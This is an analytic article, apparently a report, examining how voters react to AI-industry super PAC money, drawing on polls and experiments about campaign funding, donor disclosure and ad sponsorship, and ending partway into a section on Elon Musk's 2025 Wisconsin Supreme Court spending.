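In an invented example of 100 general-election voters, 75 say that AI money makes them less likely to vote for a candidate. They are 40 of her 45 firm opponents, 28 of her 45 firm supporters and 7 of the 10 undecided voters.

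| Voters | Number who say "less likely" | Chance of voting for her before | Chance after | Votes lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm opponents | 40 | 2% | 1% | 0.4 |
| Firm supporters | 28 | 97% | 95% | 0.6 |
| Undecided | 7 | 50% | 40% | 0.7 |
| Total | 75 | | | 1.7 |

She loses 1.7 votes in 100, so if the advertisements gained her 2, she would still come out slightly ahead. If the seven undecided voters had fallen to a 10 percent chance of voting for her instead of 40, a pollster would still have reported 75 percent, but she would have lost about 3.8 votes, more than the advertisements gained her.

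There is good reason to expect the smaller loss, because pollsters usually describe a candidate only by her donors, while on a ballot she also has a party. A Republican who dislikes AI companies may have sincerely told Data for Progress that their support counts against a candidate. But to act on that in November, he would have to help a Democrat win, or at least stay home. In a primary, all the candidates belong to the same party, so poll answers may be a better guide.

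Respondents also give up nothing by objecting to a donor, whereas a voter who acts on the same objection may have to give up a candidate who agrees with her on abortion or taxes. Respondents can use the question simply to express their opinion of AI companies, and they have little reason to weigh that opinion against issues nobody has mentioned.

Voters usually care more about other issues than about money in politics. In a 2025 poll described in Consortium News' *Most US Voters Say Rich Have Too Much Influence in Elections* (2025), voters picked the most important issues facing the country. Money in politics ranked below eight others, including inflation, jobs, immigration, health care and crime, but above climate change and education. Men were among the groups most likely to put it in their top five, at only 31 percent. Shortly before the November election, *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker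 Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) summarized polling on AI in a similar way, reporting that voters were broadly wary of AI but did not yet rank it high among the issues that decide their votes.

A campaign can try to make money in politics matter more to voters by calling it corruption. In April 2026, the polling firm Change Research surveyed battleground districts for End Citizens United, a group that wants to reduce the power of big donors. Corruption was among the top issues, according to End Citizens United's *New Battleground Polling on Corruption, Affordability, and Voter Trust* (2026). It ranked much higher than money in politics did in the 2025 poll, but "corruption" covers far more than campaign donations, and the sponsor wants Democrats to campaign on the subject.

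The same respondents often trusted neither party to clean up the system, so many voters may not trust a candidate who attacks her opponent's donors to do any better. Attacking AI money has a further problem. The industry's super PACs support both Democrats and Republicans, so her opponent can name members of the candidate's own party whom they have helped.

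## Experiments on how a candidate is funded

In the polls on AI money, respondents learned who a candidate's donors were and almost nothing else about her. In an experiment, researchers can describe the candidate more fully and vary only the funding. They assign the versions at random, so any difference in the answers too large to be due to chance must come from the funding. Respondents don't have to say, or even know, whether money matters to them.

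Several researchers have used conjoint experiments to test how a candidate's funding affects voters' choices. A respondent sees two invented candidates side by side, each described by a short list of features such as experience, party and main donor. A computer picks every feature at random. The respondent chooses a candidate, then does the same with new pairs. Suppose half of the candidates raised most of their money inside the state, and respondents choose these candidates 56 percent of the time and the others 44 percent. The in-state candidates are no more likely than the others to be Democrats or former mayors, because the computer picks those features separately. The 12-point gap therefore measures the effect of where the money came from. Researchers call this figure the average marginal component effect. It is an average over all the pairs and applies only to people who have the same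 information as the respondents. If the list also gives each candidate's party, the same fact about money may matter much less.

### What happens when voters know the party

In an experiment run through Nuffield College, Oxford, 390 American adults chose between hypothetical candidates for governor. All came from states that allow ballot initiatives, in which citizens vote directly on proposed laws. Everyone saw five facts about each campaign's money: the total raised, the average donation, the type of donor who had given most, that donor's share of the total, and whether most donations came from inside the state. A randomly chosen half also saw each candidate's party, ideology and political experience.

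Respondents who saw only the financial facts reacted strongly to them. They were less likely to choose a candidate if her average donation was high, if a single donor had given most of her funds, or if most donations came from other states. She lost support if her largest donor was a corporation and gained some if it was a labour union. The total raised mattered little, so people seemed to worry about who might control a candidate rather than how much she had to spend.

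Respondents who also saw party, ideology and experience mostly ignored the money. The advantage of having a union as the largest donor fell to about a tenth of its earlier size. The preference for in-state money shrank to a third of its earlier size and was the only funding effect still distinguishable from zero. Party and ideology had large effects, but experience had no detectable effect.

The result is less settled for an average donation of $1 million, the feature in the experiment that comes closest to describing a campaign funded by a few very rich people. Once respondents knew the candidate's party, the penalty for such donations was no longer distinguishable from zero. But the drop in that penalty, unlike the drops in the other penalties, was small enough to be chance, so the experiment can't rule out that some penalty remains.

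A candidate's party can outweigh a financial fact in voters' decisions even if they take the fact seriously. A voter might estimate how much better off she would be under one candidate than the other. Bad news about a donor lowers the estimate but changes her vote only if the estimate was close to zero. The figures below are invented, on the assumption that her uncertainty follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and that the news always lowers the candidate's advantage by 0.3.

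| Voter | Candidate's advantage before the news | Chance of a vote before | Chance after | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows nothing else | 0 | 50% | 38% | 12 |
| Leans towards the candidate | 1 | 84% | 76% | 8 |
| Firmly supports her party | 2 | 98% | 96% | 2 |
| Firmly supports the other party | −2 | 2% | 1% | 1 |

In the table, the news lowers every voter's opinion of the candidate by the same amount. But she loses more than five times as many votes among people who know nothing else about her as among her party's firm supporters.

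The results do not clearly support another possible explanation, that people had used the money to guess the party. A respondent who sees a corporate donor may assume that the candidate is a Republican, and she no longer needs that clue when the profile states the party. If so, Republican respondents should have liked the corporate donor and disliked the union, but they did not clearly do so. Democrats, Republicans and independents all leaned towards candidates with union money, although the Republican result was too uncertain to be strong evidence. Michelangelo Landgrave, a political scientist who has studied reactions to PAC money, has similar preliminary results. In CU Boulder's *Voters’ dislike of PAC donations cuts across political lines*, he said that Americans, including Republicans, seem to accept union PACs.

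The Oxford sample was small and leaned Democratic, with 46 percent Democrats and only 15 percent Republicans. That limits what the experiment can show about Republicans and probably explains some of the enthusiasm for unions. It matters less for the comparison between the two halves of the sample, because respondents were randomly assigned to see the candidates' party or not. The profiles also made the financial facts unusually prominent, since they listed no policies and the differences between the campaigns' finances were deliberately large. Voters in a real general election have more to distract them, so they would probably react even less to campaign finances.

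The experiment also described some donors as "not disclosed", which did not significantly change respondents' choices. The label may have been too mild. Campaigns routinely leave out the names of small donors, so respondents had no particular reason to think someone was hiding.

### Money from another state

The same 390 people voted on four ballot measures: a sewage bond, a carbon tax, legal marijuana and a higher minimum wage. They saw how the campaigns for and against each measure had raised their money. The funding mattered about as little as it had in the race for governor once respondents knew the candidates' parties, even though ballot measures carry no party label. Across the four measures together, respondents again cared only about whether the money came from inside the state.

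Participants presumably already knew what they thought about marijuana and did not need to look at the donors. Funding had some influence on the sewage bond, about which few people have strong feelings. A campaign on that measure gained support if it had raised a large total or if its average donation was low. The results for single measures are less reliable than the combined result, but they fit the idea that financial information has the most influence on people who have not made up their minds.

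In the half of the candidate experiment that showed only finances, Democrats, Republicans and independents each also showed the aversion to out-of-state money. Voters may take such money as a sign that outsiders will control the candidate if elected, or that she cares little about the people she would represent. They may also object to strangers interfering in their state. The experiment does not separate these reasons.

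This finding matters for AI-industry money because a national network such as Leading the Future is an outsider almost everywhere it spends. But any such penalty would be for being an outsider, not for being tied to AI, and would fall equally on a national environmental group or the gun lobby. It might also be smaller for a super PAC than for direct donations, since respondents in the experiment read about money that the campaign itself had raised. A donor can reduce the risk by also recruiting local donors.

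### Thinking less of a candidate and voting for her anyway

In two experiments that showed one candidate at a time, funding still affected how people judged the candidate when they knew his party. *Experimental Evidence on the Relationship Between Candidate Funding Sources and Voter Evaluations* (Dowling and Miller, 2017) described an invented political outsider running for an open seat in Congress. The first experiment ran in October 2010 as part of the Cooperative Congressional Election Study (CCES), a national survey shared by many universities, and the analysis covered 756 people. The description gave the candidate's main source of money and presented him as a Democrat, a Republican or neither. Respondents then rated how likely they were to vote for him, from 0 to 100.

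The average rating was 53 when his money came from individual citizens and 45 when it came from individuals and interest groups. The paper's *Supplementary Material* also gives the averages by party:

| Candidate's party | Money from individuals | Money from individuals and interest groups | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the respondent's | 73.8 | 67.7 | −6.2 |
| Not shown | 56.6 | 49.7 | −6.8 |
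| Different from the respondent's | 33.2 | 25.9 | −7.3 |

Each row compares two groups of only 50 to 60 people, so any one of these differences could be chance. Still, nothing in the table suggests that a party label removes the penalty. This is compatible with the Oxford result. A Democrat who lowers her rating of a Democratic candidate from 74 to 68 would still choose him over a Republican she rates at 33, so the penalty would appear in an experiment that measures ratings but not in one where she chooses between the two candidates.

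Dowling and Miller ran a second experiment in early 2012 on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They analysed responses from 1,463 participants, who tended to be younger and more liberal than the public. The candidate had raised $1.3 million. Some participants were told that $700,000 of it came from one source, either interest groups, individual citizens or the candidate himself. Others were told that it came from a mixture of all three, and a comparison group was told nothing about the source.

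The comparison group knew nothing about the candidate's donors, so its ratings make it possible to tell a penalty from a reward. On a scale from −3 (very unlikely to vote for him) to 3 (very likely), this group gave him an average of 0.18. Interest-group money lowered the average to −0.27. Money from individuals raised it to 0.32, a gain small enough to be due to chance. The candidate therefore lost more support from having interest-group donors than he gained from having individual donors.

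People also concluded, as economists' models predict, that a candidate with interest-group donors would serve special interests. According to the averages in the supplement, this belief strengthened by 0.94 points among supporters of the candidate's own party, but their willingness to vote for him fell by only 0.34. Among supporters of the other party, the belief strengthened by 0.75 and willingness to vote for him fell by 0.62. His own party's supporters understood what the money might mean at least as well as the other party's did, but they were more willing to tolerate it.

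In 2014, Dowling and Miller tested whether the candidate's claim to be an outsider had exaggerated the penalty by making him look like a hypocrite for taking interest-group money. Half of their 811 additional participants read a version without the claim. The penalty tended to be a little smaller without it, but the differences were not statistically significant. Extra biography did not help him much either. Among people who shared his party, the penalty for interest-group money was about a third of a point whether or not they had read that he was a college graduate and small-business owner.

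A candidate's own wealth did no such harm. Participants in 2012 rated the candidate who had put in $700,000 of his own money as highly as the one with individual donors. In the 2010 experiment, the source of the candidate's wealth mattered at least to his own party's supporters, who rated him at 70 if he had earned it and 60 if he had inherited it. These respondents did not object to private wealth as such, perhaps because they thought a candidate who funds his own campaign owes nobody a favour, unlike one who relies on a billionaire donor.

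### Candidates who refuse PAC money

Another way to measure how much a donor hurts a candidate's support is to test what the candidate gains by refusing donations. *Do candidates benefit from rejecting PAC contributions?*, by Kittler, Hardesty, Landgrave and Jenkins, describes an experiment in the 2020 CCES. The researchers registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to search the data afterwards for a favourable result. Respondents were more likely to vote for, donate to and trust a candidate who refused PAC money than one who accepted it. The researchers had expected Democrats to care much more than Republicans, but voters in both parties penalised candidates who took the money.

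This seems to conflict with the Oxford experiment, in which most financial facts stopped mattering once respondents knew the candidate's party. The two results would be compatible if respondents in the PAC experiment did not know the candidate's party. The PAC study's abstract does not mention a party label. It does report that the penalty did not depend on the *respondent's* party, but Republicans and Democrats could both prefer a candidate who refuses PAC money without knowing that candidate's party.

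Landgrave told CU Boulder that voters give a candidate's stance on campaign money as much weight as hot-button issues such as gun control. The comparison suggests that respondents also learned the candidate's position on guns, from which many people could guess a party. But it may overstate how much voters care about campaign money, because an issue that divides the public can have a small average effect. If half of respondents are 20 points more likely to choose a candidate who favours gun control and the other half are 16 points less likely, the average effect is only 2 points, even though the issue matters a great deal to everybody. Almost nobody prefers a candidate because she takes PAC money, so the effects of that stance do not cancel out in the same way. If the researchers averaged over all respondents, refusing PAC money could match gun control without being nearly as important to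 any one voter.

Even if respondents did know the party, the two experiments could both be right. Willingness to vote for a candidate can fall without changing which candidate a person prefers, as Dowling and Miller's ratings show. Voters can also infer something about a candidate's character from her decision to refuse PAC money, whereas the Oxford profiles only listed where the money had come from. The PAC experiment is good evidence that the dislike of PACs is bipartisan, but it does not establish that a voter would leave her party's candidate over PAC money in a general election. Super PACs can also still help a candidate who pledges to refuse PAC money, since she cannot turn down their help.

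### Candidates who seek help from abroad

Asking a foreign government for help is a much more serious breach of what voters expect than taking money from an interest group, which is legal and common, so it is a tougher test of party loyalty. In *(When) Would Voters Punish Candidates for Seeking Foreign Help to Win an Election?*, Tomz and Weeks describe experiments in a nationally representative survey of American adults in 2023. Some participants read about a presidential candidate who had asked another country for an endorsement, political advertisements or an investigation of the opponent. Others read about the same candidate without any such request.

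Even when the story made clear what the candidate had done, 73 percent of Democratic voters and 76 percent of Republican voters still preferred their own party's candidate. Some of the others would have preferred the other party's candidate anyway, so the request must have reduced support by less than 27 points among Democrats and 24 among Republicans. The actual loss is the difference between these figures and the same candidates' support when the story included no request.

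The candidate lost more support if she approached China or Russia than if she approached Canada or Britain, and more if she promised a favour in return, such as a trade deal. She lost less if her party's leaders defended her or if there was doubt about what had happened. A candidate with an unpopular donor can use both defences. She can say that the super PAC acts independently, and her allies can point out that the other party has rich donors too.

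Voters also judged a request much more harshly when the other party's candidate made it. Tomz and Weeks (2020), in *Public Opinion and Foreign Electoral Intervention*, had already found that even modest foreign interference splits Americans by party, and that they condemn it more readily when the foreign power sides with their opponents. Anger among the other party's voters can hurt a candidate only if it mobilises them, which the experiments did not measure.

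The votes that candidates did lose came from moderates and from members of their own party who found the request intolerable. These voters were few, but they could decide a close race. Suppose a candidate is tied at 50 percent and 5 percent of her supporters abandon her. She falls 2.5 points behind if they stay at home and 5 points behind if they vote for her opponent. A donor's money is lawful and familiar, so it would presumably drive away fewer people than a deal with Russia, but the same arithmetic applies.

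### Why primaries should be different

If party loyalty limits the backlash against a candidate over her donors, the backlash should be stronger in a primary, where all the candidates belong to one party, and in officially nonpartisan races, such as many elections for judges and mayors. Wood (2022), in *Voters Use Campaign Finance Transparency and Compliance Information*, set two experiments in a primary for an open state senate seat and found that voters reacted to campaign finance even when they knew what the candidates stood for.

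In Wood's first experiment, 504 people in the 2015 CCES read about two candidates from their own party. Julia Johnson matched the respondent's ideology exactly, while Pearl Conley was usually 20 points more extreme on a 100-point scale. Half of the respondents also saw grades from a nonpartisan transparency group. Conley got an A because she and the groups supporting her disclosed more than the law required. Johnson got a C because independent groups with anonymous donors were supporting her.

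The grades lowered respondents' likelihood of voting for Johnson from 55 to 46 on a 100-point scale and raised their likelihood of voting for Conley from 58 to 63. Johnson lost support even though she had broken no law and it was the outside groups that had decided to keep their donors secret. This suggests that voters may not excuse a candidate for an unpopular super PAC's support just because she never asked for it. But respondents had little else to go on. Those who saw no grades hardly distinguished between the candidates, despite the difference in ideology.

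In Wood's second conjoint experiment, run in the spring of 2019, 1,490 people each judged six pairs of primary candidates. The profiles included positions on immigration and sex education, the total raised, the share from small donors, and how persuasive and well informed the candidate was. Candidates who had discouraged support from groups with anonymous donors were 6 percentage points more likely to be chosen than candidates who had such support. The effect was 7 points among Democrats and 5 among Republicans. Missing a deadline for reporting donations made a candidate 12 points less likely to be chosen.

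Respondents had told Wood their own views on both policies a week or two earlier, so she could check whether they cared less about secret donors when a candidate agreed with them. Mostly they did not. The reward for discouraging secret donors stayed between 4 and 7 points whether the candidate shared the respondent's view or was some distance from it. The exceptions were the largest disagreements, which few respondents saw. In the Oxford experiment, party and ideology had overwhelmed the effect of money, but policy did not do so here. One likely reason is that Wood kept the candidates fairly close together, as they would be in a real primary. No Democrat strongly opposed either policy, and no Republican strongly supported either.

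These penalties are for secrecy, though, so a donor can avoid them by giving openly. Wood's results show that primary voters will use information about funding, but not how much support a candidate would lose if those voters learned that an AI executive had paid for her advertisements under his own name.

Dudley and Neff (2025), in *The Cost of Political Action Committee Funding*, also set their experiment in a primary but found much weaker reactions. In February 2021 they showed each of 1,666 Mechanical Turk workers a profile of a fictional presidential candidate from the worker's own party. One line of the profile stated that the candidate had either received $9,446,128 from PACs or refused PAC funds. The photograph showed a Black man, a White man, a Black woman or a White woman.

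Refusing PAC money made candidates look more ethical, less corrupt and more devoted to ordinary people. It also made them look more skilled and more likely to win, although Dudley and Neff had expected PAC money to be a sign of strength. Most of these differences were small, and participants on average thought well of every candidate, including those with $9 million from PACs. The money turned a favourable view into an unfavourable one on only one question, which was whether the candidate cared more about donors than about voters. Participants thought that candidates with PAC money did, and that candidates without it did not.

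White candidates gained most from refusing PAC money. The Black woman got no detectable benefit, and the Black man gained mainly on the question about donors. Black candidates who took PAC money often got better ratings than White candidates who took it, so they had less to gain by refusing. Dudley and Neff suggest that PAC money might make a Black candidate look like someone the political system takes seriously, but they did not test this explanation. Each version of the profile was shown to about 200 people, so some of the differences between candidates could be due to chance. If the pattern is real, taking a donor's money is riskier for some candidates than for others. The researchers asked people what they thought of the candidate, not whether they would vote for the candidate, so the experiment cannot show how many votes are at stake.

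Politicians seem to believe that primaries differ from general elections. Wood notes that candidates from Donald Trump to Elizabeth Warren rejected dark money in primaries, then accepted or planned to accept it in the general election. Of the 44 candidates who refused PAC money in the 2020 elections, 43 were Democrats, and Landgrave thinks a Republican could stand out in a primary by refusing it too, without changing any policy.

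The prediction still rests on comparing experiments that differ in many ways. None of these researchers gave people the same facts about a donor and randomly told some that the race was a primary and others that it was a general election. The Oxford experiment comes closest, because it hid the candidates' parties from half of the sample, but primary voters know more than those respondents did. They have often seen the candidates speak, and they may know whom Trump or a local union has endorsed. Such information could make donors matter less to voters, much as knowing the candidates' parties does. Voters can also know the candidates' parties in a nonpartisan race. Wisconsin's ballots list no party for Supreme Court candidates, but by the time voters heard about Musk's spending in 2025, many must have known which party backed each candidate.

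A larger penalty in primaries would not necessarily make the money more likely to backfire. If undecided voters are more sensitive to bad news about a donor, the same reasoning implies that they are more sensitive to his advertisements. Suppose that in a general election advertising gains a candidate 0.3 points, and learning about the donor lowers her support by 2 points among those who find out. If opponents do not mobilise, she breaks even when 15 percent of voters find out (0.3 divided by 2). Now suppose that in a primary both effects are six times as large, so that the advertising gains 1.8 points and the penalty is 12. She still breaks even at 15 percent. The donor could gain or lose more in the primary, but his money is more likely to backfire only if the penalty grows by a larger factor than the advertising gain, or if more voters find out about him.

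## Experiments on who pays for an advertisement

A super PAC's money never goes to the candidate, so most voters encounter it through advertisements that end with an unfamiliar name. That name can affect whether voters believe the advertisement, whatever they think of the candidate it helps. A claim that a senator voted to raise his own pay sounds more reliable from a taxpayers' association than from his opponent.

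*Reading the Fine Print* (Lesenyie 2020) starts from a theory by the political scientists Lupia and McCubbins, in which a speaker can persuade people if they think he knows the subject and wants the same outcome as they do. If they doubt his motives, he can still persuade them when something else, such as a penalty for lying, gives him a reason to be honest. A donor whom voters distrust therefore does better if a committee with a pleasant name speaks for him.

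### Attacks by groups nobody has heard of

Some viewers think less of a candidate who attacks an opponent. The political scientist John Sides describes an experiment in which Deborah Brooks and Michael Murov (2012) tested whether candidates could avoid this by having an outside group make the attack. A large, geographically representative sample of American adults saw a positive advertisement for each candidate in a fictitious race, then an attack on one of them. The attack's content was the same for everyone, but some people saw no sponsor, some saw the opposing candidate's name, and others saw the name of an invented group, "Citizens for a Better State Government".

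The attack worked better on net when the group ran it because people punished a candidate who ran it herself, not because they found the group more persuasive. When the group ran it, they had nobody on the ballot to punish. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the attack lowers support for its target by 4 points, and that airing it lowers a candidate's own support by 2. Her lead grows by 2 points if she airs it herself and by 4 if a super PAC airs it instead.

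Voters may also trust an unknown group more than a famous one. *Ads and Editorials* (Lesenyie, 2024) cites an experiment in which Weber, Dunaway and Johnson (2012) showed people equivalent advertisements and changed only the sponsor. A fictitious group, Citizens for a Safer America, was as persuasive as the National Rifle Association (NRA) even among people who liked the NRA. Across all participants, the unknown group was more persuasive than either the NRA or a candidate because it seemed more credible. People who dislike the gun lobby have a reason to reject an NRA advertisement that they don't have when the sponsor is a group they've never heard of.

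### Naming the donors

Dowling and Wichowsky (2013), in *Does It Matter Who's Behind the Curtain?*, showed 1,213 participants a real advertisement from the 2010 Senate race in Missouri, in which the super PAC American Crossroads attacked the Democrat, Robin Carnahan. According to Raw Story's *Disclosing donors hurts political attack ads but keeping them secret hurts worse* (2013), some then saw a list of the group's five largest donors and what each had given. Others read a news article that either named the group's top donors or reported that it kept its donors secret.

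People who saw the list were more supportive of Carnahan, so the attack lost some of its force. The article about secrecy weakened the attack most, while the article that named the donors had no apparent effect. Dowling and Wichowsky suggested that voters pay more attention to facts about donors when they are laid out plainly, like nutrition information on food. The result is discouraging for anyone who relies on the press to expose a donor, although one article in an experiment is a poor substitute for weeks of coverage.

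In *Sponsorship, Disclosure, and Donors*, Ridout, Franz and Fowler (2015) varied the donors themselves. An attack by an unknown group was more effective than the same attack by a candidate, but the two were equally effective once viewers learned about the group's donors. A group with small donors did no better than one with large donors, although it should have if voters resent wealth. Thinking about who was behind the group may have been enough to make viewers warier of it. In the Oxford experiment on candidates for governor, people who knew little else did object to large donations, so they may hold a candidate to a stricter standard than a committee.

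Dowling, Fowler and colleagues (2016), in *Examining the Effect of Disclaimer Options on the Effectiveness of Group Advertising*, tested the wording of the disclaimer, the short statement of who paid. They recruited 2,020 people on Mechanical Turk in March 2016. Participants read about an invented state senate race between the incumbent, Mike Erickson, and his challenger, James Cook. They then watched a professionally made ad attacking Erickson, which was the same for everyone except for its ending. The ad said Erickson had voted to raise his own pay twice and to give a $100 million tax credit to companies that shipped jobs overseas.

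| Whom the disclaimer named | Result for Erickson |
|---|---|
| Nobody | His rating fell sharply |
| "USA Forward", an invented group | About the same as naming nobody |
| USA Forward, "which does not disclose the identity of its donors" | Fewer votes than after the donor list or the candidate's version |
| USA Forward and four top donors, with sums from $1.1 million to $3 million | A smaller fall, but the difference from naming nobody could be chance |
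| Cook, his opponent | The smallest fall, reliably less than after naming nobody |

Erickson's rating fell by more than a point on a five-point scale whoever had paid for the advertisement, and only 16 percent of participants said they would vote for him. Cook's version hurt Erickson less than the others did, so an attack by a candidate seems to be less persuasive as well as provoking resentment of the attacker.

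The researchers suggest that requiring a list of top donors may be an effective reform, but their evidence is thin. The list did better than the statement that the donors were secret, but it did not differ reliably from the ordinary disclaimer it would replace. The attack also complained about "special interests", and the researchers acknowledge that this may have made all viewers think about money, obscuring the differences between versions. All four donors were invented, so viewers could react to the sums but not to anyone's reputation. A list headed by an AI executive they disliked might have a larger effect.

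A line saying that the donors were secret had little effect here, yet the article about secrecy had hurt American Crossroads more than the donors' names did. The experiments on candidates had similarly mixed results. The label "not disclosed" made little difference in the Oxford experiment, but a poor grade for transparency lowered support for a candidate in Wood's. This is probably because secrecy reduces support only when somebody presents it as a fault. An article or a poor grade does that, but a few words at the end of an advertisement are easy to miss.

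In the 2014 state elections, groups that hide their donors supported the winner or attacked the loser in 63 percent of the races where they spent money, according to a count that Dowling and colleagues cite. The figure for all independent groups was just under half. The secretive groups may have done better only because they chose races that their side was already likely to win.

These experiments show voters discounting an attack when they know who funded it, rather than punishing a candidate. None of the reported results shows that the attacked candidate ended up better off than if nobody had attacked him.

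### Bland names

Legal scholars use the term "veiled political actor" for a donor who campaigns on a ballot measure under a name that hides the source of the money. In 2010 the utility Pacific Gas & Electric supplied $46.4 million of the $46.5 million raised in support of California's Proposition 16, which concerned publicly owned utilities. Lesenyie notes that the company created a group called Californians to Protect Our Right to Vote. The measure got only 47 percent of the vote, though it might have done worse if the company had campaigned under its own name.

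Lesenyie's 2020 experiments varied the disclosure on six real advertisements about ballot measures. In three of them, adding the committee's name made no difference compared with no disclosure, and in other cases it reduced support. Viewers who learned a major donor's name reacted mostly according to how credible they thought the donor was. A bland committee name could therefore win over people who would have rejected the same argument from its real backer. Lesenyie's earlier policy brief, *Reading the Fine Print?* (2016), gave "Citizens for Safety" as an example of a name that can deceive voters. Moving the disclosure from the last five seconds to the first five did not help viewers remember the sponsor.

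Lesenyie calls the rejection of distrusted donors a backlash. But the experiments compared versions of an advertisement with each other, so they don't show that such a donor would have done better to stay out of the campaign.

Knowing who the donor is can help a voter even if she doesn't object to the donor. Lupia's 1994 study of Californian ballot measures on car insurance found that voters could use the insurance industry's position as a cue. A voter who has no time to read an AI bill could do the same with the names of the companies on each side, but only if she learns them.

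### What a viewer at home learns

People in a laboratory learn far more about an advertisement's sponsor than people watching television do. In *Ads and Editorials*, Lesenyie notes that the disclosure fills about 5 seconds of a 30-second advertisement. It can work only if the viewer is paying attention, can see it clearly and recognises the donor. Researchers usually ensure at least two of these conditions. Dowling and colleagues, for instance, had a narrator read the disclaimer aloud to people they were paying to watch.

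Real voters also hear from other people, often before they see an advertisement. Lesenyie tested this by showing 327 university students an advertisement about a Californian ballot measure, after some had read a newspaper editorial that argued the opposite. The editorial changed support for the measure in every case. Naming a credible donor on the advertisement had a much less consistent effect, and where it helped to overcome the editorial, the change was fairly small. The students were mostly liberal and knew a lot about politics. The donors were chosen for their credibility, so the experiment doesn't show how much an unpopular donor's name would hurt an advertisement among voters who have already heard the other side.

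The largest difference is in what the disclaimer contains. An ordinary disclaimer on a super PAC's advertisement gives the committee's name, which had no effect in the USA Forward experiment. Surveys suggest that Americans have heard very little about even the most prominent groups that advertise, according to Knight Foundation's *Demystifying the money behind campaign advertising*. Yet such groups accounted for over 60 percent of the $565 million spent on advertising in the 2026 congressional races by early March, by the count of the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertisements.

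By 2016, Massachusetts required groups to list their top five donors, and some versions of the DISCLOSE Act, a bill in Congress, would have required something similar nationally. Even such rules might reveal little about AI-industry money. Leading the Future raised $25 million in the first quarter of 2026, all of it from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and its two founders, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). It passed $5 million each to American Mission and Think Big. In the second quarter it gave them $10 million each, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026).

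A viewer who looked up American Mission's donors would therefore find Leading the Future, and would have to look up that group's donors to find Andreessen Horowitz. If a top-donor rule covered only direct donors, the advertisement would name Leading the Future, which nine in ten Americans had not heard of in April 2026.

### AI money in advertisements about other things

One of Leading the Future's first two candidate advertisements supported Chris Gober, a lawyer running in a Republican congressional primary in Texas. Gold (2025), in *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*, reports that it called him a "Trump conservative". American Mission paid for the advertisement, which did not mention AI directly and referred only to "promoting American technology investment" in the race to beat China. Gober was open about his own sympathies and told CNN that he wanted to champion the "world-class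 innovators" in his district. But a viewer would have learned much more from the advertisement about his loyalty to Trump than about what his sponsors wanted.

By mid-March 2026, American Mission had spent more in Texas than any other AI-related group, according to The Texas Tribune (2026), which also describes other advertisements by such groups that don't mention AI. Jobs and Democracy PAC, whose name is just as uninformative, belongs to the rival network of Public First Action, NBC News reported. *'I got crushed'*, a news report carried by News Times, puts the two networks' combined spending on races across the country at more than $37 million by June and describes the text of their advertisements as very generic.

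Such an advertisement hides the donor behind a committee's name and the donor's aim behind another subject. The experiments tested only the effect of hiding the donor. None varied whether an advertisement mentioned the sponsor's line of business, so we can't estimate from them how many votes a network gains by leaving AI out. It probably gains some, because many people tell pollsters they want stricter AI rules. But an advertisement about drug companies does nothing to make light regulation more popular, so the network has to hope that the winner remembers who helped.

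Most of these experiments also used attack advertisements, whereas the Gober advertisement praised the candidate it was meant to help. Viewers can easily connect a praised candidate with the people who paid, but after an attack they have no obvious candidate to blame for the group's donors. The protection that Brooks and Murov found may therefore be weaker for advertisements that praise a candidate, which AI networks often run, at least among viewers who discover the source.

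Leading the Future does mention AI in some of its advertisements. Its other early advertisement criticised Alex Bores, a New York candidate, for wanting to regulate AI at the state level. Build American AI, the network's nonprofit arm, planned to spend millions of dollars on a campaign for data centres, starting in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin. The nonprofit had about $50 million in August, according to Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026). Unlike the network's super PACs, it does not have to disclose its donors, according to Citation Needed, which tracks the network's spending.

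### How concealment changes the limit on spending

In the net-change formula, hiding the donor lowers *q*, the share of voters who learn who paid. It may also raise *p*, the average drop in support among those who find out, because they can object to the concealment as well as the donor. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a candidate gains 1.5 points from a donor's advertisements and that opponents do not mobilise.

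| Donor's approach | Share who learn the source | Average drop among them | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 9% | 10 points | +0.6 |
| Hidden, and stays hidden | 2% | 10 points | +1.3 |
| Hidden, then exposed | 30% | 12 points | −2.1 |

On average, a donor does better by staying hidden if the chance of exposure is below about 21 percent. At that point, he can expect to gain 0.6 points whether he is hidden or open. If concealment itself angered voters more, making the drop after exposure 20 points, the candidate would end up 4.5 points worse off and the break-even chance would fall to about 12 percent.

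The higher figure may be too pessimistic for most AI super PACs. In the experiments where secrecy did the most harm, people read that a group had kept its donors anonymous. Leading the Future reports its donors to the FEC, so the candidates it supports can say that its donors are public. Voters might still resent an advertisement that seemed designed to mislead them about its purpose, but the experiments did not test that.

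Exposure also usually requires an opponent with a motive and enough money to advertise. Wright of CNN reported that Think Big attacked Bores over his former employer Palantir's work for the immigration enforcement agency ICE, even though a Palantir co-founder was among the network's backers. Jobs and Democracy PAC answered with advertisements about billionaires trying to buy the seat. In a district where nobody will pay for such an answer, exposure may be very unlikely, and the threat of a backlash would then do little to limit a donor's spending.

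## Elections in which a donor became the issue, 2019 to 2025

In spring 2025, Elon Musk openly backed the conservative judge Brad Schimel for the Wisconsin Supreme Court while running the Trump administration's cuts to the federal government. Two days before the vote, he held a rally in Green Bay, where he wore a cheese-shaped hat and gave two voters cheques for $1 million each. "I'm not phoning it in," he told the crowd, according to Reuters' *In Wisconsin court race, megadonor Musk's role helps fuel Democratic turnout* (2025). Schimel lost to the liberal candidate, Susan Crawford, by ten points.

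How much Musk spent depends on what is counted. WisPolitics counted about $21.7 million that his political groups put into advertising and canvassing, and another $3 million that he gave the state Republican Party. Neither figure includes the $100 that one of his groups offered every voter who signed a petition against "activist judges", or the $1 million cheques that three signers received. Sandler (2025), in *Why Wisconsin Supreme Court elections are so expensive*, puts that giveaway at $30.3 million and Musk's total at $55.9 million, in a race that cost $144.5 million. The giveaway figure is the least certain. Musk's America PAC reported more than $27 million of "petition incentives" in a federal filing for the first half of 2025 but, as WisPolitics' *Filing* notes, did not specify how much of this went to Wisconsin.

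Democrats answered with a campaign they called "People v. Musk", according to WPR, the state's public radio network. By election day, the share of voters who knew who was paying, *q*, must have been close to one.

### What Musk's involvement was worth

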